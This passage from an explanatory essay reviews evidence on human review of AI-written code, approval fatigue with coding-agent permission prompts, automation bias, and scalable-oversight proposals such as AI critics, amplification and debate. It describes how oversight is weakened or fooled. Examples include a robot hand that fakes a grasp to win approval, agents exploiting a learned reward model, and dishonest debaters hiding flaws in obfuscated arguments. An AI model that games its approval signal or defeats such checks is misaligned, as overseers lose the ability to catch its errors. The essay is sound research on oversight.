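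The model is also not fitted to data. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate what share of today's AI work is verifiable, how fast experience fades, or how often AI checkers repeat the mistakes of the systems they check. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, enjoyed the paper's ideas but wondered in his newsletter, *Import AI 447*, whether its theory sections were "theory slop", included more for show than to support the argument. That is a little harsh, since the equations show which assumptions produce the result. But we can't use them to work out whether the runaway risk zone contains 2% or 40% of the work that firms now give to AI.

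## What happens to human review when AI output multiplies?

Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will skip many checks once AI makes work cheap while checking stays expensive. Software is the best place to test this prediction. Programmers were the first to use AI agents on a large scale, and every pull request records who wrote it, who reviewed it and how long the review took.

### A company that set out to double its output

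In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a target of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month, and it put no limit on how much AI they could use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

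Developers who took up AI early were already much more productive than the rest, so simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. The researchers instead measured how much each developer's output changed, then compared that with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting to use AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22, the estimated gain from AI is about 18% (1.3 / 1.1). If everybody had responded to the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, both numbers would have risen and the increase would have cancelled out.

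The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up over months of use. Two stricter methods produced estimates of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

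The extra pull requests don't look like padding. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. But the researchers could not measure how useful the added code was.

The growth in pull requests adds to reviewers' work regardless of how much of it AI caused. The number of active developers had also grown, so the company's total volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its early-2025 level, so the average reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

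### Where the extra pull requests went

The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The total number of pull requests grew a lot over the same period, so these declines don't necessarily mean people reviewed less. The table converts the shares into rough counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

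| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while their silent approvals doubled. Careful human review therefore grew only as fast as the company added reviewers, as Naito's condition would suggest. Nearly all the other pull requests got a silent approval or no human review, and the number with no human review rose about ninefold.

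Automated reviewers covered many of the pull requests that people didn't review. The share of pull requests that got an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, passing the share that got a human review within months of the target. Since only 16% had no AI review by the end, AI must have reviewed at least half of the pull requests that no person reviewed.

Reviewers did not get faster as AI output surged. In 2025, the time from the first piece of code to merging rose for the slowest tenth of all merged pull requests, peaking at about 66 hours. It then fell, mainly because more pull requests bypassed careful human review. Among pull requests that still got a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

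The company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written by the end. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, people were just as likely to review the AI-written ones as the others. They also left about 9% more comments on the AI-written ones and took about 20% longer to get them from first review to merge. So the drop in human review was probably due more to the volume of pull requests than to any special trust in AI.

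### Was the missing review needed?

If human review had been catching many faults, cutting it should have let more through. One sign of this would be more reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones. But the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and it did not rise for developers who took up AI.

The researchers also checked whether authors soon had to fix code they had merged. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, authors were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after merging other changes. But they were also about five points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general.

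This could mean that much of the human review was dispensable. Even in early 2025, half of all pull requests got only a silent approval, and an approval that takes a few seconds may not catch much. Some companies have already acted on this view. One example in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) is the software company StrongDM, which tells its AI agents that people must not review the code. The guidelines of OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, which makes a free operating system, instead require human review of every pull request.

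The other possibility is that reverts are too coarse a measure. A company reverts a change only if somebody notices a problem and would rather undo the change than patch it. In the payment example, the log full of card numbers might go unnoticed for a year. If customers complained about being charged twice, an engineer would probably write a fix, and the revert count would stay the same.

Bug fixes grew faster than other work at the company. By April 2026, AI use was associated with 2.6 times as many bug fixes per developer, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced.

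Rare but serious incidents would barely change these numbers. If the share of pull requests that cause a serious incident tripled from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the share of reverts would rise by at most 0.2 percentage points, which ordinary monthly variation could easily hide.

Older evidence also suggests that human review matters. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues in which participation in code review predicted how many defects turned up after release. The study predates AI reviewers, and it found a correlation, so well-run projects may simply have had both more review and fewer defects.

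The company's experience therefore makes it plausible that firms can hand much routine review to AI without an obvious rise in ordinary faults. It is much weaker evidence about serious faults, security holes, or code that becomes hard to maintain years later. Because AI review replaced much of the human review, the company's experience also can't show what would happen without any review.

### Open-source AI projects

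One company with an unusual target and unlimited AI may not be typical. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public collections of code from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were commonly used, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted rose from about 6,300 lines a quarter to 17,700. By the end, 17% of pull requests carried a visible trace of AI, such as a label added by a coding tool. The real figure must be higher because many tools leave no trace. Undetected use might also explain why contributors with no detected AI use more than doubled their output.

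Human review held up better here than at the company. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, almost the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI, but this gap depends on how the average is calculated.

Suppose a project with 100 contributors receives 100 AI-written pull requests and reviews 80% of them. Another project has two contributors, whose agents submit 400, and it reviews 40%. If every pull request counts equally, people reviewed 48% of the AI-written work. If each project counts in proportion to its number of contributors, the average is 79%, because almost all the contributors work on the first project. In the real data for June 2026, the review rates were 71% with AI and 79% without when every pull request counted equally, but both were 78% when Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects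 by number of contributors.

So most contributors work on projects that review AI-written code about as often as other code, and the gap comes from projects where a few people produce a lot of AI-written code. The first average describes how much AI-written code goes into use without human review, while the second better reflects what a typical contributor's project does.

Review was much rarer for the accounts with the highest output. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter and called their owners "fleet operators". People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024, but only 20% in June 2026. Over the same period, the accounts' share of all merged pull requests grew from about 5% to 15%.

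The researchers defined these accounts only by volume and did not check whether they used AI. Some surely belong to people running teams of AI agents, but others may not. Much of the fall also comes from projects that joined the data later. In the 332 projects that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of the accounts' pull requests in June 2026.

Reviewers also left fewer comments per line of code. In early 2024, they left about four for every thousand changed lines in reviewed pull requests. By June 2026, that had fallen to 1.8 for work without signs of AI and 1.4 for work with them. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers were paying less attention.

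The decline looks milder in the monthly figures. In early 2024, the average reviewed pull request without signs of AI changed about 370 lines and drew 1.45 comments. In June 2026, it changed about 600 lines and drew 1.10. Comments per pull request fell by about a quarter, and the rest of the drop in comments per line came from longer pull requests. AI-written pull requests drew as many comments each but were longer, at about 770 lines. The line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody would normally read. Still, a reviewer who writes fewer comments on a change that is 65% longer is probably reading less of it closely.

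### What reviewers say about the work

Pull request records don't show whether someone who approved a change without comment spent an hour reading it or only glanced at it. Newman and colleagues therefore asked reviewers at a large multinational software company where nearly everyone has access to AI. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen because they review a lot of code, then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. The table shows the share of respondents who said each problem had become more or less common since AI-assisted coding began.

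| Problem | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Pull requests that are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Authors who can't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| Code that is subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |

Only about 9% of those invited responded, and people who are fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to answer. But the results fit the records from He and colleagues' company, where reviewers kept up by approving more without comment.

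The complaint about authors suggests that each pull request can also take more work to review, which pull request counts don't measure. Authors used to know their code because they had written it, but now they may submit code they have hardly read, and the reviewer has to work out what it does and why. One interviewee described asking authors why they had made a choice and being told that the AI did it and they had left it like that. Another used to review colleagues with a good record less strictly, but now gives every pull request the scrutiny an intern's work would get, because a good record no longer shows how carefully the author checked a given change.

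This resembles the firm in Catalini and colleagues' model that saves money by skipping a check while others bear the damage. Here the author saves time and a colleague has to do extra work, which Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) call "reviewability debt" in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* Their survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries found that reviewers' willingness to spend time on an AI-written pull request depended on whether it had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the standard automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Reviewers did not reject pull requests simply because AI had written them.

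Reviewers also reported a benefit. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards larger questions such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. If machines catch the misspelt names and missing tests, people can spend their time on whether the change should be made. But some of the shift happened because reviewers no longer had time to read every line. And 56% were putting more effort into checking that a pull request solved the right problem, partly because its purpose was often unclear.

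AI review tools did not clearly relieve the pressure on reviewers. In the survey, 82% of respondents had used AI to help with reviews, and most of them thought it improved their speed and quality. Yet those who used AI found it no easier to keep up than those who didn't, and if anything slightly harder. Overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI, so the tools may still help, but the result suggests that any time they save has not offset the growth in volume.

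### Reports from inside the AI companies

AI companies have gone further than most in letting AI write their code. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers had spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024, reading eight times as much at the same pace would take the entire working day. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code overstate the productivity gain, but they are a fairly good measure of the workload for a reviewer who has to read every line.

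The same report mentions backlogs outside code review. Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue. In computer security, the company's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in widely used software within weeks, and repairing them became the slow step. So a backlog doesn't always mean a shortage of checking, since people may know that a flaw is real and still lack the time to fix it.

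Bodkin and colleagues cite a later figure from Anthropic, that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. This means Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. They point out that a person could do all three without understanding the result. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. His remark shows that skipping the code is no longer limited to careless beginners, though it doesn't show how common the practice is at OpenAI.

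Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how new and experienced users outside the company supervised its coding agent, Claude Code, between late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users.

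Anthropic suggests that people learn to let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving every step. That is a sensible way to use scarce attention, and the increase in interruptions is evidence that experienced users are still watching.

Interruptions are only weak evidence that people would catch a serious mistake. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. The next, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who notice that an agent is stuck may still miss that it is about to leak a password. Anthropic also compared people with different amounts of experience, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start.

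The agent can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This saves people from watching for every unclear instruction, but it depends on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, so it won't ask when it is confidently wrong.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

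Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, unless the user had turned this off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An attentive person would also approve 97% if that share of commands were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Testing whether people notice harmful commands requires knowing which commands are harmful.

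Anthropic therefore planted some dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because the command never ran.

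Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. About 17% of testers blocked it early in a session, but only about 5% did after seeing 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked most of the same commands.

We would expect this pattern if people miss errors more often when errors are rare. Each tester saw one dangerous request among many safe ones, and a longer run of safe requests gave them more reason to expect the next one to be safe too. Tiredness could also explain the pattern, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The people who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

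Real users might do better, since the testers had no code of their own to lose and nobody would hold them responsible for a disaster. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing manual approval with its own automated check. Even so, the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and six out of seven testers let them through.

Real users don't seem to value the permission requests much either. Nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from a command line had written rules that let it run almost any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off.

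Approving a command takes a second or two, so we can't infer from the 13.6% how many faults people catch when they spend 40 minutes on a pull request. But the earlier calculations depend heavily on the assumption that reviewers catch every error in the work they check. Under that assumption, the ten reviewers would find six of the 50 errors in each day's 1,000 items. If they caught only 13.6% of the errors in the work they checked, they would find fewer than one a day.

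Spot checks would become less informative too. If reviewers catch every error, 2,995 checks that find none rule out an error rate above 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If they catch 13.6% of errors, the same result rules out only rates above about 1 in 136. A company that doesn't know what share of errors its reviewers miss can't tell which conclusion to draw. It could find out by planting errors, as Yin and colleagues propose.

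### Accepting the machine's answer

Approval fatigue makes people stop checking properly. Those who do check may still make mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having evidence that should make them doubt it. For example, an engineer might notice that a retry could charge a customer twice, but assume the AI handled it elsewhere.

This problem may have affected the clinician in Huang and colleagues' example, who matched the experts on 15 chest X-rays with an AI's help and 17 without it. But a difference that small could easily be chance.

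In Newman and colleagues' survey, 46% of those who had encountered AI review said that, at least half the time, they feared their own review had been insufficient after relying on the AI. This measures worry rather than missed faults, and a reviewer who worries may be more careful than one who doesn't. But it means that adding an AI checker can change how the person checks, so a company that counts on a human and an AI as two independent safeguards may find that the human has started to rely on the AI.

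Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), as quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, argue that the way companies now develop and deploy AI agents does not support effective human oversight and helps to degrade it. If they are right, an organisation has to change what it asks people to do, because telling them to be vigilant won't solve the problem.

Making people answerable for their decisions seems to help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias. Bodkin's group expects the same of engineers who know that an auditor may ask them to explain their work. The experiment is old, though, and accountability doesn't give reviewers more time. A reviewer who is responsible for forty pull requests and has time for four may just become more anxious or refuse to approve anything.

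Employers often reward writing code over reviewing it. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees had to merge three pull requests a week, a target that reviewing other people's changes didn't count towards. Another complained that managers see how quickly AI can produce code and leave review out of their plans. In the survey, 27% of respondents had seen an organisation encourage or reward code review, and respondents rated this among the more helpful measures.

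### Asking people better questions

How a tool presents a decision may matter as much as who is responsible for it. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely.

Plans may also be wrong more often, or users may reject them because they have changed their minds. Those rejections would be useful too. A plan can reveal a choice the user had not thought about, such as whether to retry a payment at three in the morning, while it is still very easy to change. A request to run one command among dozens rarely does that, and most users can't judge it without knowing what the other commands do.

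The code reviewers in Newman and colleagues' survey favoured measures that make each review easier. The most popular was having authors check their own work, by hand or with AI, before asking for a review. Of those who answered, 41% had seen this in use and 27% put it among the two most helpful measures. The second most popular was giving reviewers more information about what the author meant to achieve. Other measures included refusing pull requests above a certain size and stating whether AI wrote the code.

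One interviewee explained why it is useful to know how much of a pull request AI wrote. When people write the code, the reviewer checks every condition for logic errors. Another said that if AI wrote all of it, the reviewer also has to ask whether the change is the right one at all. Some interviewees said AI's share is hard to label, and others didn't find such labels useful in practice.

These are opinions about what helps, and Newman and colleagues did not test whether the measures reduce faults or save time overall. Some of the measures move work from the reviewer to the author. That could still save time, because an author who has just instructed the agent knows what they wanted and can check for it faster than someone else could. But an overloaded author may just click "approve" without checking carefully.

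He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the amount and thoroughness of review as well as for output. Companies should also decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, they argue, and keep track of the code that nobody reads any more. In their case, the company measured merged pull requests, which showed the doubling of output but not the ninefold rise in changes that no person had reviewed.

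### Losing the ability to check

Better questions won't help a reviewer who no longer understands the code. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make a system harder to oversee. Bodkin and colleagues highlight one of her reasons, the loss of mental skill. The person in charge gets less practice at the work but still has to step in when the machine fails.

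Experimental evidence suggests that relying on AI can stop people from learning skills in the first place. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). Those who used AI were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults, and on average they were not significantly faster. Reading code and finding faults are the skills a code reviewer needs most.

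The experiments concern people learning something new, so they fit Catalini and colleagues' missing junior loop better than Bainbridge's worry about experts. An engineer with twenty years of experience may keep most of their skill after a year of letting AI write the code. The result also reflects how the participants used AI. Someone who asks for an explanation and then writes the code might learn more than someone who copies the answer.

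Code review used to be one way junior engineers learned and senior ones kept up. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% of respondents agreed that their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed. One reviewer felt like a go-between who passed comments back to a language model. Half of respondents agreed that code review had become less useful for learning new ways to program, and 28% disagreed.

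Opinion was more evenly divided on whether review had become less useful for understanding the company's own code, with 43% saying it had and 38% saying it had not. One interviewee had built an agent to review code but was reluctant to let it run every day on its own, because reviewing was his main way of finding out what was happening in the product.

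## How can one AI help people check another?

Pull requests at He and colleagues' company tripled, but the median reviewer still commented on only about three a month. Several researchers conclude that people should stop trying to keep up. They argue that machine output needs to be checked as fast as machines produce it, and that a person who can't judge a whole piece of work can often judge a short criticism of it.

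In *The End of Code Review*, the software researcher Monperrus (2026) argues that having agents write code while people approve it is a dead end, because the queue grows with the agents' output and overloaded reviewers approve whatever looks plausible. A shorter essay by Monperrus gives the rule "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on code review, yet one study at Microsoft concluded that reviews there did not catch deep errors in logic. Human reviewers see the changed lines and get tired, while an agent can read the whole file, the tests, the documentation and the history of every function, then write a fix and test it.

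Even Monperrus would keep people for high-risk changes, new designs, and code that a named person must legally answer for. The shop's payment code would probably qualify. Monperrus argues from existing evidence, much of it from SWE-bench, a benchmark on which agents now fix most of the real software faults they are given. Those agents start with a description of the fault, whereas a reviewer has to notice faults that nobody has described.

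In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo would start by having ordinary users rate AI behaviour, which would give developers far more ratings than they could collect themselves. But they don't expect human ratings to be enough in the long run, because AI systems will make decisions faster than people can follow, and a system that learns from human approval may learn to fake success. In one experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball instead moved between the ball and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was holding the ball.

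People could use an AI tool to help them supervise another AI, such as a model that imitates their ratings, or they could hand the supervision to an AI. Tallinn and Ngo note that the tool still needs human input. In an early experiment, when people stopped supplying new ratings, the AI agents found undesirable behaviour that the model scored highly.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike says the long-term aim is for machines to do all the intellectual work of evaluation, so that people can concentrate on expressing their preferences. Researchers have proposed several ways to achieve this.

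### Critics that point out flaws

An AI critic reads another system's work and reports what is wrong with it. For the payment change, the process might go like this:

1. The agent submits its pull request.
2. The critic reports that the shop will charge customers twice if they pay with a second card before the retry.
3. The critic supplies a test, in which one card fails, another succeeds, and the clock moves forward forty minutes.
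4. The engineer runs the test, sees two charges and sends the change back.

The engineer needs perhaps two minutes to check each possible fault the critic reports. If it reports five, the human check takes ten minutes instead of two hours, and the maximum speedup for the whole job rises from five times to sixty. Leike hopes for this saving, which relies on Christiano's point that flaws are easy to confirm once somebody has found them.

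The engineer saves that much only by not reading the rest of the code, so the critic must rarely miss a serious fault. It must also rarely raise false alarms. If it reported sixty faults and fifty-five didn't exist, ruling those out would take up the two hours again.

Leike recommends testing whether an AI critic helps by planting errors, as Yin and colleagues propose for human reviewers, and running a randomised trial. Each evaluator sees either a real answer or a subtly flawed version of it, with or without the critic's help. Because the flaws are planted, researchers can tell whether each judgement is right. However, the critic could learn to recognise edited text rather than errors. In an early study of this kind, people who read AI critiques of summaries found more flaws, though Leike described the effect as fairly subtle.

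Those early studies also found that AI critics sometimes invent problems, and that larger models write better critiques but also produce work that is harder to criticise. So progress in AI can make checking both easier and harder, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critic helps a weaker AI judge. A stronger model answered programming problems or logic puzzles and argued for its answers, and the judge decided whether each answer was right. In a second condition, the judge also got the opinion of a critic, a copy of the stronger model that was free to agree or disagree. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers.

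| Problems | Stronger model | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. In the other three pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. A single critique produced almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. With simpler instructions, the first pairing gained only 7.3 points.

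Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own after receiving the criticism, summarising it instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the tasks all had answers that a computer could check. But the finding suggests a simple test before installing a critic: measure whether it beats the people or models it is meant to help.

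### Splitting a judgement into parts

A critic helps when the work contains a flaw it can point to. Another approach is to divide the whole judgement into pieces small enough for a person. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls this factored cognition, in which a person breaks a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. An AI could propose the split. "Is this payment change safe to release?" might become:

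- Does the code stop retrying once the customer has paid in some other way?
- Can anything in the log identify a card?
- What happens if the bank accepts a payment but its reply never arrives?

An engineer can settle each question in a few minutes by reading one function or running one test. But it is hard to decide whether good answers to all of them would make the change safe. If the list had left out the first question, the engineer could have answered all the others correctly and still approved the double charge.

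Answering every small question by hand would soon take too long, so a related proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, uses AI to answer them. A person answers hard questions with the help of AI assistants that answer the smaller questions within them. A model then learns to give the person's answers directly, and copies of it become the assistants for harder questions.

Leike describes a similar series of levels. People can judge level-one tasks unaided, so they can train a reliable assistant for those. With its help they can judge level-two tasks, such as writing a large program, because the assistant can find bugs. Judging level-three tasks requires an assistant that does level-two work, which people can't check unaided. Leike worried that such a system may be better than its trainers at telling which tasks they can check, and could do anything on the others. He did not know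 how to tell when people could trust the assistant, but thought that level two alone would get them very far. Tallinn and Ngo likewise call recursive supervision, in which AI supervises AI, promising but speculative.

### Tracing a dispute to one fact

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue before a human judge. One wins when the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

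The debate doesn't cover every argument for and against. A debater wins by showing that a single statement of the opponent's is false, so the two keep narrowing the dispute until the judge can settle what remains. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a pull request too large for a person to review:

1. The coding AI submits the change and defends it as correct.
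2. The reviewing AI objects that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input.
3. The coding AI works through the function for that input and arrives at the right value.
4. The reviewing AI disputes one step, where the code calls a function from a library. It says this function behaves differently.
5. The coding AI cites the library's documentation.
6. The reviewing AI replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one on the live system.

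The judge looks up the version number, which takes a minute, and never has to understand the rest of the pull request.

If the reviewing AI is right about the version, the coding AI's defence fails. If it is wrong, the judge has ruled out only this objection. To conclude that the whole change is sound, the judge has to assume that the reviewing AI picked its best objection and would have found a better one if the change had a serious fault.

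### What the debate theorem proves

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to work out what problems a debate could settle. A judge who checks a single answer can handle problems in NP, where a right answer comes with a short proof. With debate, the same kind of judge can handle problems in PSPACE, a class computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the calculation takes.

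Counting primes shows how one AI can help people check another. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven, and Bob wants to prove her wrong to a judge who can add but can test only one number to see whether it is prime.

1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says there are four primes from 0 to 7, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false.
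2. Bob challenges the upper half. Alice says there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15.
3. Bob challenges 12 to 15. Alice says there is one prime in 12 and 13 and another in 14 and 15.
4. Bob challenges the last pair. Alice has to name a number, and says 15.

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. Because her total was wrong, at least one part of it had to be wrong at every stage, and Bob only had to follow the wrong part. For the primes below 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion), the same method takes sixty rounds and leaves the judge one number to check.

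Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the step's number, the disputed value and the two values it depends on. For a computation of *s* elementary steps, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits (yes-or-no values). That is about 33 bits for a billion steps and about 34 for two billion.

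This is the best theoretical argument that human oversight is not a bottleneck. When code doubles in length, an engineer who reads it line by line needs twice as long, but this judge reads only one more bit.

But the theorems assume that both debaters play perfectly, however much computing that takes, and that they don't collude. They also assume that the judge is an algorithm that always applies its rules correctly, and that the question has a definite answer. The manager may not have decided whether to retry cards at three in the morning. Irving and colleagues present their result as an analogy. They worry that human judges might believe whatever fits their existing opinions and fail to check a logical step full of words they don't understand.

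### Flaws that cost too much to find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit this limit. Suppose *x* is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. Alice claims that *x* is prime. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them.

Alice divides the numbers up to the square root of *x* into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of *x*. She and Bob both know that one of the ten claims is false, but Bob can't tell which. If he picks a range at random, he has a one in ten chance of being right. Alice then divides that range into ten more, and his chance of being right both times falls to one in a hundred, so Alice will almost certainly win.

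In the pull request example, the coding AI might offer a long argument in which each step looks reasonable but the conclusion is wrong. The reviewing AI might be sure that something has gone wrong but unable to say where. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it arose naturally in earlier experiments with debate, so it can occur without a cunning adversary.

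*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoided the problem by having the debaters write out the complete argument in steps a person could check. An honest debater then needs only a reasonable amount of computing power. For a large pull request, though, the coding AI would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, which loses much of the advantage of focusing on one dispute.

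### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the false step. He only has to say how likely each step is to be true:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into a few smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each.
3. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and divides that claim further.
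4. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

Alice earns more the further off Bob's probabilities are, provided she has said whether they are too high or too low. In the secret primes example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and give each range a 10% chance. Alice can't find the factor either, so she will usually choose a range that has none. Bob's estimate for that range is then off by only 0.1, and after another round like this the error shrinks to about 0.01, so Alice earns very little by hiding the flaw.

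Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do well on average against any dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only with a "stable" argument, whose conclusion isn't too sensitive to any of its parts.

Suppose 60 studies have tested a drug, and 40 found that it works. At least ten of those 40 would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. If each of the 40 has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 20%, even if the errors tend to occur together. A 40-step proof, however, fails if any step is wrong. If each step has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that the proof fails is 87%.

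The method would accept the argument about the drug but could reject a correct argument that is long and delicate. Rejecting a good answer is safer than accepting a bad one, but many useful arguments about software are delicate, because one wrong line can break a program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a coding AI could support its work with many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them.

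The method also has practical drawbacks. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims in each round, so each round can include only a few. The honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks with each level of the debate. If the stability factor is 4, as in the drug example, and the debate goes five levels deep, the guarantee is only 1/4,096 on a scale where the last round is worth up to 1. A signal that small may be hard to learn from when human verdicts are noisy.

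Another reason to check the proof carefully is that an earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the current authors found and fixed.

### Debates in front of people

In Irving and colleagues' first debate experiment, the judge was a simple image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Debaters who saw the whole image and chose which pixels to reveal raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Later studies with language models had mixed results. Debate helped most when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, which suggests that part of the benefit came from showing the judge new evidence.

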